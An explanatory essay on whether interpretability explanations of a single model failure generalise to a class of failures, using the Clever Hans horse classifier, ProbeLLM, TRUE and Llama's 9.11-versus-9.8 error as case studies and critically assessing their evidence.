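# Whether explaining one model failure explains the class of failures it belongs to

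## What it means to explain one failure and to explain a class

A post-hoc explanation is an account after the fact of what caused a trained model's output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can often give one for a single wrong or harmful answer. They might find, for example, that a particular word in the prompt or a group of internal units led the model to the mistake. People who want to repair a model usually need to explain many answers that went wrong in much the same way, and an explanation of one may not fit the rest. This problem arose before today's chatbots, with an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, but most recent work on it concerns language models.

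### From scores to a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

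The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Most systems instead sample a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" turns up about one time in three. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1 beforehand shifts probability toward the most likely tokens; at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

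A token-level explanation is an account of why the model produced one particular token on one particular input. Under sampling, the same prompt may give a wrong answer on one run and a right one on the next, so a cause inside the network can at most explain why the wrong token was likely. Whether a cause changes the output also depends on the margin between the top tokens. In the example, "all" leads "the" by 0.3, so anything that adds 0.4 to the logit of "the" changes the greedy choice. On a prompt where the lead is 2, the same addition doesn't change the output. The same cause can therefore act equally strongly in a failure and a success.

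### The instruments

Attribution means scoring how much each input token or internal part contributed to an output. The open-source package *circuit-tracer*, for example, computes the direct effect of input tokens and active internal units on the output logits. Ablation means removing a part of the model, or replacing its activity with a neutral value such as its average, and observing what changes. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the internal activity (a fixed pattern across many units) to change the model's behaviour, such as making it refuse more often. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that successful steering shows that changing a direction can control the model's behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering.

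A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. They often support the claim by showing that ablating the subset changes the behaviour on some set of prompts. Other subsets may produce the same behaviour, so "a circuit" is usually safer than "the circuit".

Single units inside a language model tend to be hard to interpret, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's internal activity with a small number of active units. These units are called latents, or features in many papers, and many of them respond to something a person can name. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. Joshi and colleagues point out that quite different sets of latents can score about equally well on both. Even when a label predicts when a latent becomes active, the latent may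 not affect the output.

An attribution graph shows which internal parts of a model influenced which others as the model produced an output from one input. In the method of *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, researchers replace parts of the model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then trace the computation on a chosen prompt through this replacement. The imitation is imperfect. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind a particular output.

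### One output, or a kind of output

The claim that a model gave a particular output because of C differs from the claim that it fails in that way because of C, and evidence for one may not support the other. Philosophers distinguish singular causation (a drought caused a famine) from general causation (drowsy driving causes crashes). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives two examples in which the singular claim is true and the general one is false. In the first, someone reaching for his cigarettes knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. His reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes doesn't generally cause carpet stains. In the second, a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, but hitting trees doesn't generally get balls into holes. An explanation of a single model failure may likewise be correct about its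 prompt but depend on circumstances that rarely recur.

"Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitos do not carry it, and on one view general causal claims work the same way. Suppose that a model answers 20,000 questions about the years of historical events and gets 200 wrong, and that a researcher traces one error to a confusion between two people with the same surname. On this view, "The model gets years wrong because it mixes up namesakes" might be true even if namesakes caused only ten of the 200 errors. Someone fixing the model needs to know whether they caused ten or 190. A class-level explanation, meaning a claim that one cause or a stated set of causes produces the failures in a class, is therefore of little use until it states what proportion of the failures it accounts for.

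Joshi and colleagues make a similar point using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them. The lowest rung is association (does this internal activity occur alongside refusals?), the next is intervention (does changing the activity change how often the model refuses?), and the highest is counterfactuals about a single case. Their example of a counterfactual question is what change in the internal activity would have made a model refuse after a user's prompt had bypassed its safety training. Answering this requires the strongest evidence on the ladder, yet the answer holds only for that one run of the model. Extending it to other inputs requires a structural model, which describes how the variables determine one another. An intervention over many prompts covers more cases, but it supports a claim about an average effect under the conditions tested,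 and a new kind of jailbreak may fall outside those conditions.

In a pilot study, the same researchers annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the result concerns wording and doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong. It is still a reason for some care with sentences of the form "C causes the failure".

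### Two ways to draw the class

A failure class can be defined by behaviour or by mechanism. A class defined by behaviour contains outputs that go wrong in the same way, such as all 200 wrong years, while one defined by mechanism contains failures with the same internal cause, here the errors that came from mixing up namesakes.

Medicine groups some illnesses by symptom and others by mechanism. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, contrasts "fevers of unknown origin", which share only a symptom, with diseases such as multiple sclerosis, where one underlying process accounts for the symptoms, the lesions on a brain scan and the response to drugs that dampen the immune system. She argues that a shared mechanism makes two illnesses the same disease. She also distinguishes the underlying cause from the historical one, since smoking may lead to lung cancer in one person and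 heart disease in another. The same distinction can be made for model failures, since one feature of the training data could cause several different faults inside the network.

If every class is defined by mechanism, as doctors do, an explanation of one failure generalises to its class by definition. For example, if namesake errors are defined as errors that come from confusing namesakes, no experiment could show that one had a different cause. The definition also doesn't explain the other wrong years, which look the same to the user. A mechanism class is worth defining when it predicts something further, such as that one repair will work on all its members. Finding out how much of the original problem it accounts for requires going back to the behavioural class and counting how many of the errors have that mechanism.

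The behavioural class is also weak because someone has to choose how broad it is. Shared names might explain most wrong years for battles and coronations but very few wrong numbers in general. An investigator who sets the boundary after seeing which failures fit can make almost any explanation look general.

### Coverage, specificity and repair

Three measurements help test whether an explanation holds for a behavioural class. Coverage is the share of failures in the class in which the named cause is present. Specificity is how rarely the cause is present when the model does not fail. Repair is the share of held-out failures (ones not used to find the explanation) that removing the cause prevents, weighed against the damage to correct outputs.

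Coverage and specificity resemble the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, define sensitivity as the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disorder, and specificity as one minus the false-positive rate. Their paper began with one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. They put the probability that she had the disorder at about 5%, even though the test looked almost perfect, because the disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000.

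When a model failure is rare, a feature present in most of the failures can still occur mostly in right answers. Suppose the namesake confusion is present in 180 of the 200 wrong answers, a coverage of 90%, and in 5% of the 19,800 right ones, or 990 answers. Then only about 15% of the 1,170 answers that show the confusion are wrong. The confusion may well contribute to the errors, but some other factor must determine when it leads to a wrong answer.

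Oxygen is the standard example of a cause with coverage but not specificity. It is present at every fire, but also nearly everywhere that nothing is burning. The counterpart in a model is a component that every answer depends on. Ablating it removes the wrong years along with the right ones, so reporting how many errors an ablation removes means little without also reporting how many correct answers it removes. A cause may also have specificity without coverage. If it occurs in no correct answers but in only five of the 200 wrong ones, an explanation that names it accounts for those five and not the other 195.

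Even high coverage and high specificity together do not guarantee repair. The named activity might be a by-product of something earlier in the network that also causes the failure, in which case removing the activity does not prevent the failure. Or the activity might be a real cause, but another pathway would produce the failure without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a terminally ill patient who dies of an accidental morphine overdose but would otherwise have died of her disease. Because networks can contain similar alternative pathways, a failed repair does not refute the explanation of the original output, but it does show that the explanation leaves out something the repair would have to address.

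A cause can also both raise and lower the chance of the same effect. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too, and if the two effects are equally large, they cancel. Removing a component might likewise fix some failures and create as many new ones. A researcher who compared only the overall error rate before and after would then conclude that the component had no effect.

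A repair can also succeed by ablating a part that played no role in the error. When the wrong token leads by a margin as small as the 0.3 in the four-word example, almost any disturbance may flip the answer. A sensible control is to ablate other parts of similar size and check whether the failures disappear as often.

### How many cases it takes

One explained failure shows that the cause exists and can produce a failure of this kind. It puts almost no limit on the exceptions. Let p be the share of exceptions in the class, the failures in which the cause is absent. If someone draws n failures at random, the chance of meeting no exception is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

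(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 failures that all show the cause, 0.05^(1/30) is about 0.905, and the bound is about 9.5%.

| Failures drawn at random, all showing the cause | 95% upper bound on exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the calculation to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. Their shortcut is 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 cases. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a vascular injury, and the upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The shortcut works only when there are no exceptions. With three exceptions among 30 cases, the corresponding upper limit is about 24%.

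The bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess. Winkler and colleagues show how much earlier knowledge can lower it. For a new contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, 3/n gives 1.8%, while a calculation that starts from the known risk of the old agent gives 0.11%. Most kinds of model failure have no comparable record to start from.

The formula assumes that the cases were chosen at random. It doesn't apply when researchers pick a failure because it is striking or because their tools give a readable result on it, as they more often do. Suppose namesakes cause 100 of the 200 wrong years, the other 100 have scattered causes, and attribution graphs are legible only for the namesake errors. An investigator who sets aside the illegible cases can explain 30 failures and find namesakes every time. The formula would put the share of exceptions below 9.5%, when the true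 share is 50%. Choosing more cases in the same way would lower the calculated bound without correcting the bias. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) makes the corresponding point about generalizing from one model to others: describing a single case is a legitimate aim, but general conclusions need an unbiased sample that represents the population.

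The failures may also not be independent. Thirty rewordings of one question are closer to one draw than to 30. And if the investigator adjusts the description of the cause as each new case comes in, the 30 cases cannot test the explanation, because they helped to shape it. To claim the bound, an investigator has to fix the class and the cause beforehand, draw the failures, analyse every one, and count any that cannot be analysed as possible exceptions.

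## The horse classifier that read a copyright tag, and the grouping of failures

Analysing every case in a class is slow when a person has to read each explanation. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues automated part of that work in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They did so after explanations of an image classifier's decisions on single photographs exposed an odd fault. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers use the name for models that get right answers from an irrelevant cue.

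### The tag in the corner

The classifier used Fisher vectors, a technique older than today's deep networks. Software measures many small patches of a photograph, condenses the measurements into one long list of numbers, and passes the list to a simple classifier that computes their weighted sum. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained one such classifier for each of the twenty kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The horse classifier did about as well as a deep neural network. Its average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the real horse photographs above the others, was 80.45%, against 81.60% for the network. Averaged over all twenty kinds, the Fisher vector classifiers were well behind, at 59.99% against 72.12%.

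To see what each model had used, they made heatmaps by a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output score and hands the score back through the model towards the pixels, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

Here R_j is the share unit j has received, and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a share of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 7.5 and 2.5. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score.

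The network's heatmaps for horse photographs were brightest on the horse and rider. For some of the same photographs, the Fisher-vector heatmap was brightest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark had such a tag, and those photographs all came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

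A heatmap only divides a score among pixels, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier stopped recognising the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The tag convincingly explains the classifier's output for those pictures, but it can't fully explain how the classifier recognised horses, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag.

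### Clustering the heatmaps

Their method for the rest, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), sorts the heatmaps so that nobody has to look through them one at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. For the horses this was 20 by 20 squares, and grids of 5, 10 or 50 squares a side gave much the same result.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most, then look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The technical name for this is spectral clustering.
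4. Decide how many groups there are. The clustering yields a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and completely separate groups would each contribute a zero. Real groups are loosely connected, so the investigator looks for several values close to zero followed by a jump.
5. Look at the pictures in each group, and test anything suspicious by changing the images.

For the Fisher-vector classifier, the jumps pointed to four groups of heatmaps. One group was bright on a horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two were bright on the copyright tag, one in portrait-oriented photographs and the other in landscape-oriented ones. The same analysis of the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single main cluster.

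The tag accounts for two of the four groups, probably because it sits in a different place once portrait and landscape pictures have the same shape. The method sorts by where in the image the score came from, so the number of groups can differ from the number of causes. One cause can show up in two places. If a model used two different cues in the same corner, the method could also put them in one group.

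Most of these outputs were correct, so the analysis mainly explains right answers that rest on a bad cue. Errors follow when the tag appears without a horse, as with the tagged car, or a horse appears without the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't count these errors directly, but they compare each model's recall, the share of horse photographs it identified, on tagged and untagged photographs. The Fisher-vector classifier had considerably higher recall on the tagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

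Comparisons like this can mislead without the heatmaps. Both models also had higher recall on photographs with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps were bright on the horses and the riders' knees, not on the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose the network seems to have recognized easily. In terms of the causal ladder, the hurdles were associated with the network's successes but probably did not cause them.

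Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using the groups to improve the model or the dataset. To measure the improvement, someone would have to retrain the classifier on photographs without tags and count its errors before and after.

SpRAy also found that the neural network used a cue the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by eye. The software that prepared the photographs had made them square by repeating the pixels at the edges. An aeroplane in flight usually has plain sky around it, so the added strips were plain blue. For one cluster of aeroplane photographs, the heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom borders, where these strips were.

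They then made every aeroplane photograph square in five other ways, including cropping, mirrored edges and strips of random noise. Each change lowered the average score for "aeroplane"; noise lowered it most and sky-blue strips least. On roughly 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes, adding plain strips of a fitting colour raised the score. This tests a class-level claim better than the tagged car does, since it covers all the photographs in the class and thousands outside it, but it measures average scores, not how many answers changed. The researchers reported that the network didn't rely mainly on the borders to recognise aeroplanes.

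### Cues that nobody suspects

One discovery of this kind doesn't show how often heatmaps expose an unsuspected cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting cues in the training data, so they knew the right explanation in advance. They used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each paired with a single class. In the hand radiographs, for example, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty.

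They also checked that each model relied on its cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the class in question, then counted how many the model now assigned to that class. They treated a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every class.

They then compared the explanations from the two kinds of model. To imitate an investigator who doesn't know the cue, they used only images without it. If the faulty model's heatmaps look like the normal model's on these images, the investigator gets no warning. They tested four ways of making heatmaps, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence. None could conclusively detect an unknown cue. When the researchers knew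 the cue and looked for it, the heatmaps and the concept method detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.

When an image contained the cue, the heatmaps could also falsely indicate that a model relied on it. A heatmap that highlights a copyright tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it until someone removes the tag and checks whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

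The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each participant rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only the classifier's predictions, and the researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible irrelevant cues. For participants who weren't warned, none of the explanations effectively revealed that the model relied on a cue. Even for those who were, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for the concept method, and only for visible cues.

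These results apply less directly to SpRAy than to the practice of checking a few heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues did not include layer-wise relevance propagation among their four methods, and their test for unknown cues leaves out the images that contain the cue. SpRAy runs over the whole dataset, where a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so nobody had to know which images to pick. SpRAy would probably have more trouble with a blurred background, which has no small bright spot to cluster on, and it would miss a cue that never appears in the available images.

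Later work has only partly answered the criticism. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score all types of explanation on cues that the user doesn't know about, and concludes that some of them may be effective. It also notes that researchers have no agreed method for comparing explanations, so some of the disagreement may come from how each team measures success.

### Grouping the failures

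SpRAy sorts a model's outputs, both right and wrong, by the part of the image that led to them. Slice discovery, developed largely for image classifiers, starts from the errors instead. An algorithm looks for slices, meaning coherent subsets of the data on which the model does unusually badly, and a person or another model describes what the examples in each slice have in common. For a horse classifier, one slice might be horses photographed at dusk. That description helps a developer find the errors, but it explains them only if something about dusk causes them.

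*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a common mechanism or cause. The goal is to group failures by how the model fails, not just by what the question is about. The tool, ProbeLLM, generates test questions whose answers it can check by running code or searching the web. It starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. Another language model uses these to write new questions, some on quite different topics and some that are small variants, such as the same question with one name swapped for another. The search returns most often to questions that led to further failures, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

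ProbeLLM then groups the failures. For each one, GPT-5.2 compares the model's answer with the correct one and describes the error. ProbeLLM converts the question and the error description together into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Huang and colleagues call this a failure-aware embedding. Embedding only the questions would mostly group the failures by topic. A clustering program finds dense regions of embeddings and leaves isolated failures ungrouped.

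To describe a group of failures, ProbeLLM takes a few from its centre and several from its edge, and pairs each one at the edge with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. A language model then writes the description from this evidence. For example, a model might miscount the days between two dates whenever the interval contains 29 February. The central failures alone might suggest that it is bad at date arithmetic. A pair of nearly identical questions, where the model fails only the one with the leap day, would suggest more accurately that it miscounts when the interval includes a leap day. The pairs are a small check that the description is specific enough, because it has to fit the failures but not the similar questions that the model answered correctly.

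Huang and colleagues ran the tool on twelve models from 2024 and 2025, with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. The share of wrong answers ranged from 31%, for GPT-oss-20b on questions derived from a language-understanding benchmark, to 90%, for Llama-3.1-8b on programming problems. Since the search steers towards questions that the model fails, these figures do not describe ordinary use. ProbeLLM found more and smaller groups than the same kind of clustering found among failures on the existing benchmarks:

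| Model | Groups from existing benchmarks (average size) | Groups from ProbeLLM (average size) | ProbeLLM failures left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) | 37.0% |
| Ministral-14b | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) | 37.5% |

The last column gives the share of failures that no description covers. Among the five models for which Huang and colleagues report it, the lowest share is 31.7%, for Grok-4.1-fast. Even if every description were correct, together they would cover only between half and about two thirds of the failures found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed nearly 59% of the 500 questions, or about 290, so a single description of an average group, which has 13.6 failures, covers under 5% of them.

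These proportions don't reliably estimate those in the wider class either, because the search does not draw failures at random. The search also helps to create the groups, since ten versions of one hard question with the names swapped may form a tight cluster. The results also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini-2.5-flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and those failures formed six groups. It failed 56% of the questions written by Llama-3.3-70b, and those failures formed eleven groups.

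Across the twelve models, the number of groups rose with the error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more different ways. That may be true, but every model was asked the same number of questions, so weaker models also had more failures to cluster. That alone would probably produce somewhat more groups, even if their failures were no more varied.

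They also offer a proof that local search will confirm a failure mode. It assumes that every failure sits in a neighbourhood of similar questions on which the model fails with probability at least p. After n independent variants, the chance of finding at least one more failure is then at least 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 97% for p = 0.3 and ten variants. The formula is correct, but the proof counts one further failure as confirmation. A second failure nearby suggests that the first was no fluke, but it doesn't show that the two have the same cause. The proof also assumes that failures come in such neighbourhoods, which is part of what an investigator would want to find out.

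Five annotators, all computer science students, judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, so a few of the recorded failures may not be failures. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.4 for specificity. This is good evidence that readers find the groups coherent. But the annotators compared each description with failures from its own group, so their ratings measure how well it fits the examples it came from. A held-out test would compare error rates on new questions that match the description and new questions that narrowly miss it.

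A group of errors can also make sense to a reader without sharing a mechanism. The grouping is based on GPT-5.2's account of each error and uses no information about the internals of the model under test. (Work on circuits, discussed below, instead clusters prompts by attribution scores for internal parts.) Topic also still influences the groups. When GPT-5.2 is itself the model under test, one of the groups that Huang and colleagues single out centres on hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy. The model does poorly on this subject, and it could get such questions wrong for several reasons.

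They did attempt a repair by training two models on a mixture of discovered failures and questions the models already answered correctly. Performance improved on a set of error-prone questions, with most of the gain coming by 150 to 200 training examples, and stayed stable on ordinary benchmark questions. The failures are therefore useful for training, but the experiment doesn't show whether the descriptions are right, because the training used the questions themselves and did not remove any particular cause.

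### Changing the suspected cause

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) adds an intervention. Its cluster-level step begins with a small group of problems that call for similar reasoning. A language model compares the wrong solutions with reference solutions, finds where they diverge, and proposes general failure modes such as "overlooking constraints". Yang then adds the suspected condition to problems the model had solved, removes or simplifies it in problems the model had failed, and recalculates the correct answers where necessary.

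Since several conditions may act together, Yang divides the effect among them with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A condition's Shapley value is the difference it makes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the conditions. Suppose condition A alone lowers accuracy by 30 points, B alone by 10, and both together by 50. A accounts for 30 points if added first and 40 if added second, so its value is 35 and B's is 15. Yang's experiments use five conditions per group, which gives 32 combinations to consider.

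Yang applied this to six groups of mathematics, logic and code problems. No single condition came close to explaining a whole group. The largest value in each group ranged from 0.13, for simple code functions, where three errors tied, to 0.37, for area calculation in prealgebra. Repeating the analysis on random subsets gave broadly the same list of conditions. In the least stable groups, the lists typically shared three or four conditions out of five. The order of importance was less stable. With 40 problems per subset, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.33 and 0.44. At 0.33, two rankings agree on the order of two thirds of the pairs.

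Changing the suspected condition gives stronger evidence than finding a description that fits, but the change may have unintended effects. Simplifying the area calculation in a problem also makes the whole problem easier, so a model might then succeed even if area had nothing to do with its mistake. Simplifying a different step by a similar amount would be a useful control. Yang also measured the effects on the same groups from which the failure modes were derived, so the values do not show how many new errors the same conditions would explain.

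## Why a model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Yang tested suspected causes by rewriting the questions. Researchers with access to a model's weights can instead keep the question the same and change the activity inside the network. They have done this for a mistake that became well known in 2024, when language models that could solve difficult math problems often said 9.11 was larger than 9.8. *Number Cookbook* (2024) lists a similar error, "9.11 > 9.9", among the surprising errors of capable models. Two investigations traced the mistake in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with public weights. The first pointed to associations with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks, and the second to the format of the prompt.

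### Bible verses and September 11

In October 2024, the non-profit research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in Llama are active on a prompt and lets the user turn them up or down. These neurons are units of the model itself, unlike latents, which come from a second network.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in the model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which uses the same software to study moral reasoning, explains how it works. The software collects the passages on which a neuron is most active, and a language model proposes descriptions from them. A simulator then predicts the neuron's activity from each description, and the software keeps the description that gives the best predictions. To group the neurons, GPT-4o-mini shortens the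 descriptions, a clustering program joins similar ones, and GPT-4o-mini summarizes each group in a title, such as "Bible verses". The process doesn't check these titles against the neurons' activity.

When the prompt asked about 9.8 and 9.11, the main suspected causes of the error were groups of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar, so a model that partly read the numbers as verses or dates might call 9.11 larger. In the second of the two investigations, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) reports that suppressing these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%. Sandoval doesn't specify which comparisons this covers, or whether it means 21 percentage points or about a fifth of the errors, which would leave about four in five.

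In the 2024 conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Transluce co-founder Steinhardt presented Monitor as a way to understand "why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11". This claim is about language models in general, and a partial repair in one model is weak evidence for it.

### The same question in two formats

Sandoval found that Llama's answer depended on the text around the question. When the prompt was "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" followed by "Answer:", the model was right every time. When the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", it was always wrong. In Meta's official chat format, it was wrong in either 95% or 100% of runs; the paper gives both figures.

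Sandoval used the logit lens to find where the model's computation starts to differ between the two formats. This method converts the activity at each layer into the token probabilities the network would give if it stopped there. At layer 25 of 32, the top prediction in the working format was "9", with a probability of 22%. In the question-and-answer format, "9" had a probability of 0.3%, and the top prediction was "both". Because "9" is the first token of both "9.8" and "9.11", this result suggests that the model is about to name a number but doesn't show which one. Sandoval nevertheless treats layer 25 as the point where the model commits to the right answer.

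Sandoval tried to repair the error by copying activity from a run in the working format into a run in the failing one. Each layer of a model like Llama has attention heads (32 per layer in Llama), which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which then processes the result at each token. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention part of layer 10 produced the right answer, but copying the attention part of layer 9 or 11 did not, and neither did copying only layer 10's MLP. When Sandoval copied attention from the failing format into the working one, the error appeared there too.

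The failed attempts at layers 9 and 11 are a control for the repair, and the two-way result is better evidence than a repair alone. It suggests that, for this question, the attention in layer 10 differs between the formats in a way that affects the answer.

Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. All the trials repeated one question at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so every run should give the same answer. The interval therefore measures how repeatable one computation is. As evidence about other number comparisons, the 1,000 trials count as a single case, so the upper bound on the rate of exceptions is 95%.

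As tested, the repair also needs a correct run of the same question to copy from, so it could not help with a question that the model gets wrong in every format.

### The even-numbered heads

The paper's title refers to Sandoval's more surprising claim that any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough for the repair, that seven always failed, and that no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concluded that even heads compare numbers and odd heads do something else.

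This is doubtful because the numbers on the heads are only labels, and nothing in the network's design gives even-numbered heads a different function. If half of the heads specialised in comparing numbers, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones is about one in 600 million. A fault in how the experiment selected heads seems more likely.

Sandoval explains the threshold of eight heads by saying that five latents must all be active and that each even head contributes to two or three of them. The arithmetic is wrong, at least if one contributing head is enough to activate a latent. Every group of eight even heads activates all five latents, so each latent can have at most seven even heads that don't contribute to it. A group of seven fails to activate a latent only if it consists of exactly those seven heads, so at most five groups of seven could fail. On Sandoval's account, all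 11,440 of them do.

The reported amount of testing is also hard to believe. Running every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each would take about 6.5 million runs. The paper reports a total of four to five hours on one graphics processor, which would require more than 360 runs a second. Its introduction also states that the repair works only with all 32 heads.

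Sandoval also proposes that the format causes the error because latents that respond to the question-and-answer layout override latents that handle numbers. The layout latents were about 1.5 times as active in the failing format. Sandoval acknowledges that the latents were labeled by when they are active, not by causal tests. Causal tests matter because a difference between failing and successful cases may not cause the error. In layer 10, format tokens received 75.6% of the attention when the model failed and 59.4% when it succeeded, but changing that share had no effect on the error.

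NYU Tandon's online summary, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, claims a 60% improvement in accuracy with no effect on overall performance. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace for the repair to work. The paper includes no measurement of how the repair affects the model's other answers.

### Other pairs of numbers

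Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. In each pair, the smaller number has more digits after the decimal point, so each could cause the same mistake.

| Pair | Answer in the question-and-answer format | Result of the layer 10 repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Corrected |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Not corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
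| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

The paper's text counts this as success on four of five pairs. But the model had failed on only two of them, and the repair fixed one, the pair Sandoval had used to find the repair. It did not fix the other, which was the only held-out failure.

Sandoval's suggestion that the model may split 10.9 and 10.11 into tokens differently seems unlikely. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, note that Llama 3 8B, the model's predecessor, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "10" is one token, just as "9" is. A simpler possibility is that Sandoval had no good run to copy from, because the model's answer on this pair was unclear even in the working format.

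The other explanations also fit these five pairs poorly. Verse 8:12 comes after verse 8:7, so a model that read the numbers as verses should have failed on 8.7 and 8.12, but Llama got that pair right. An association with September 11 could explain the failure on 9.11 but not the one on 10.11. Both wrong answers involve a number ending in ".11", which might be a clue, but if two of the five pairs failed at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were those two.

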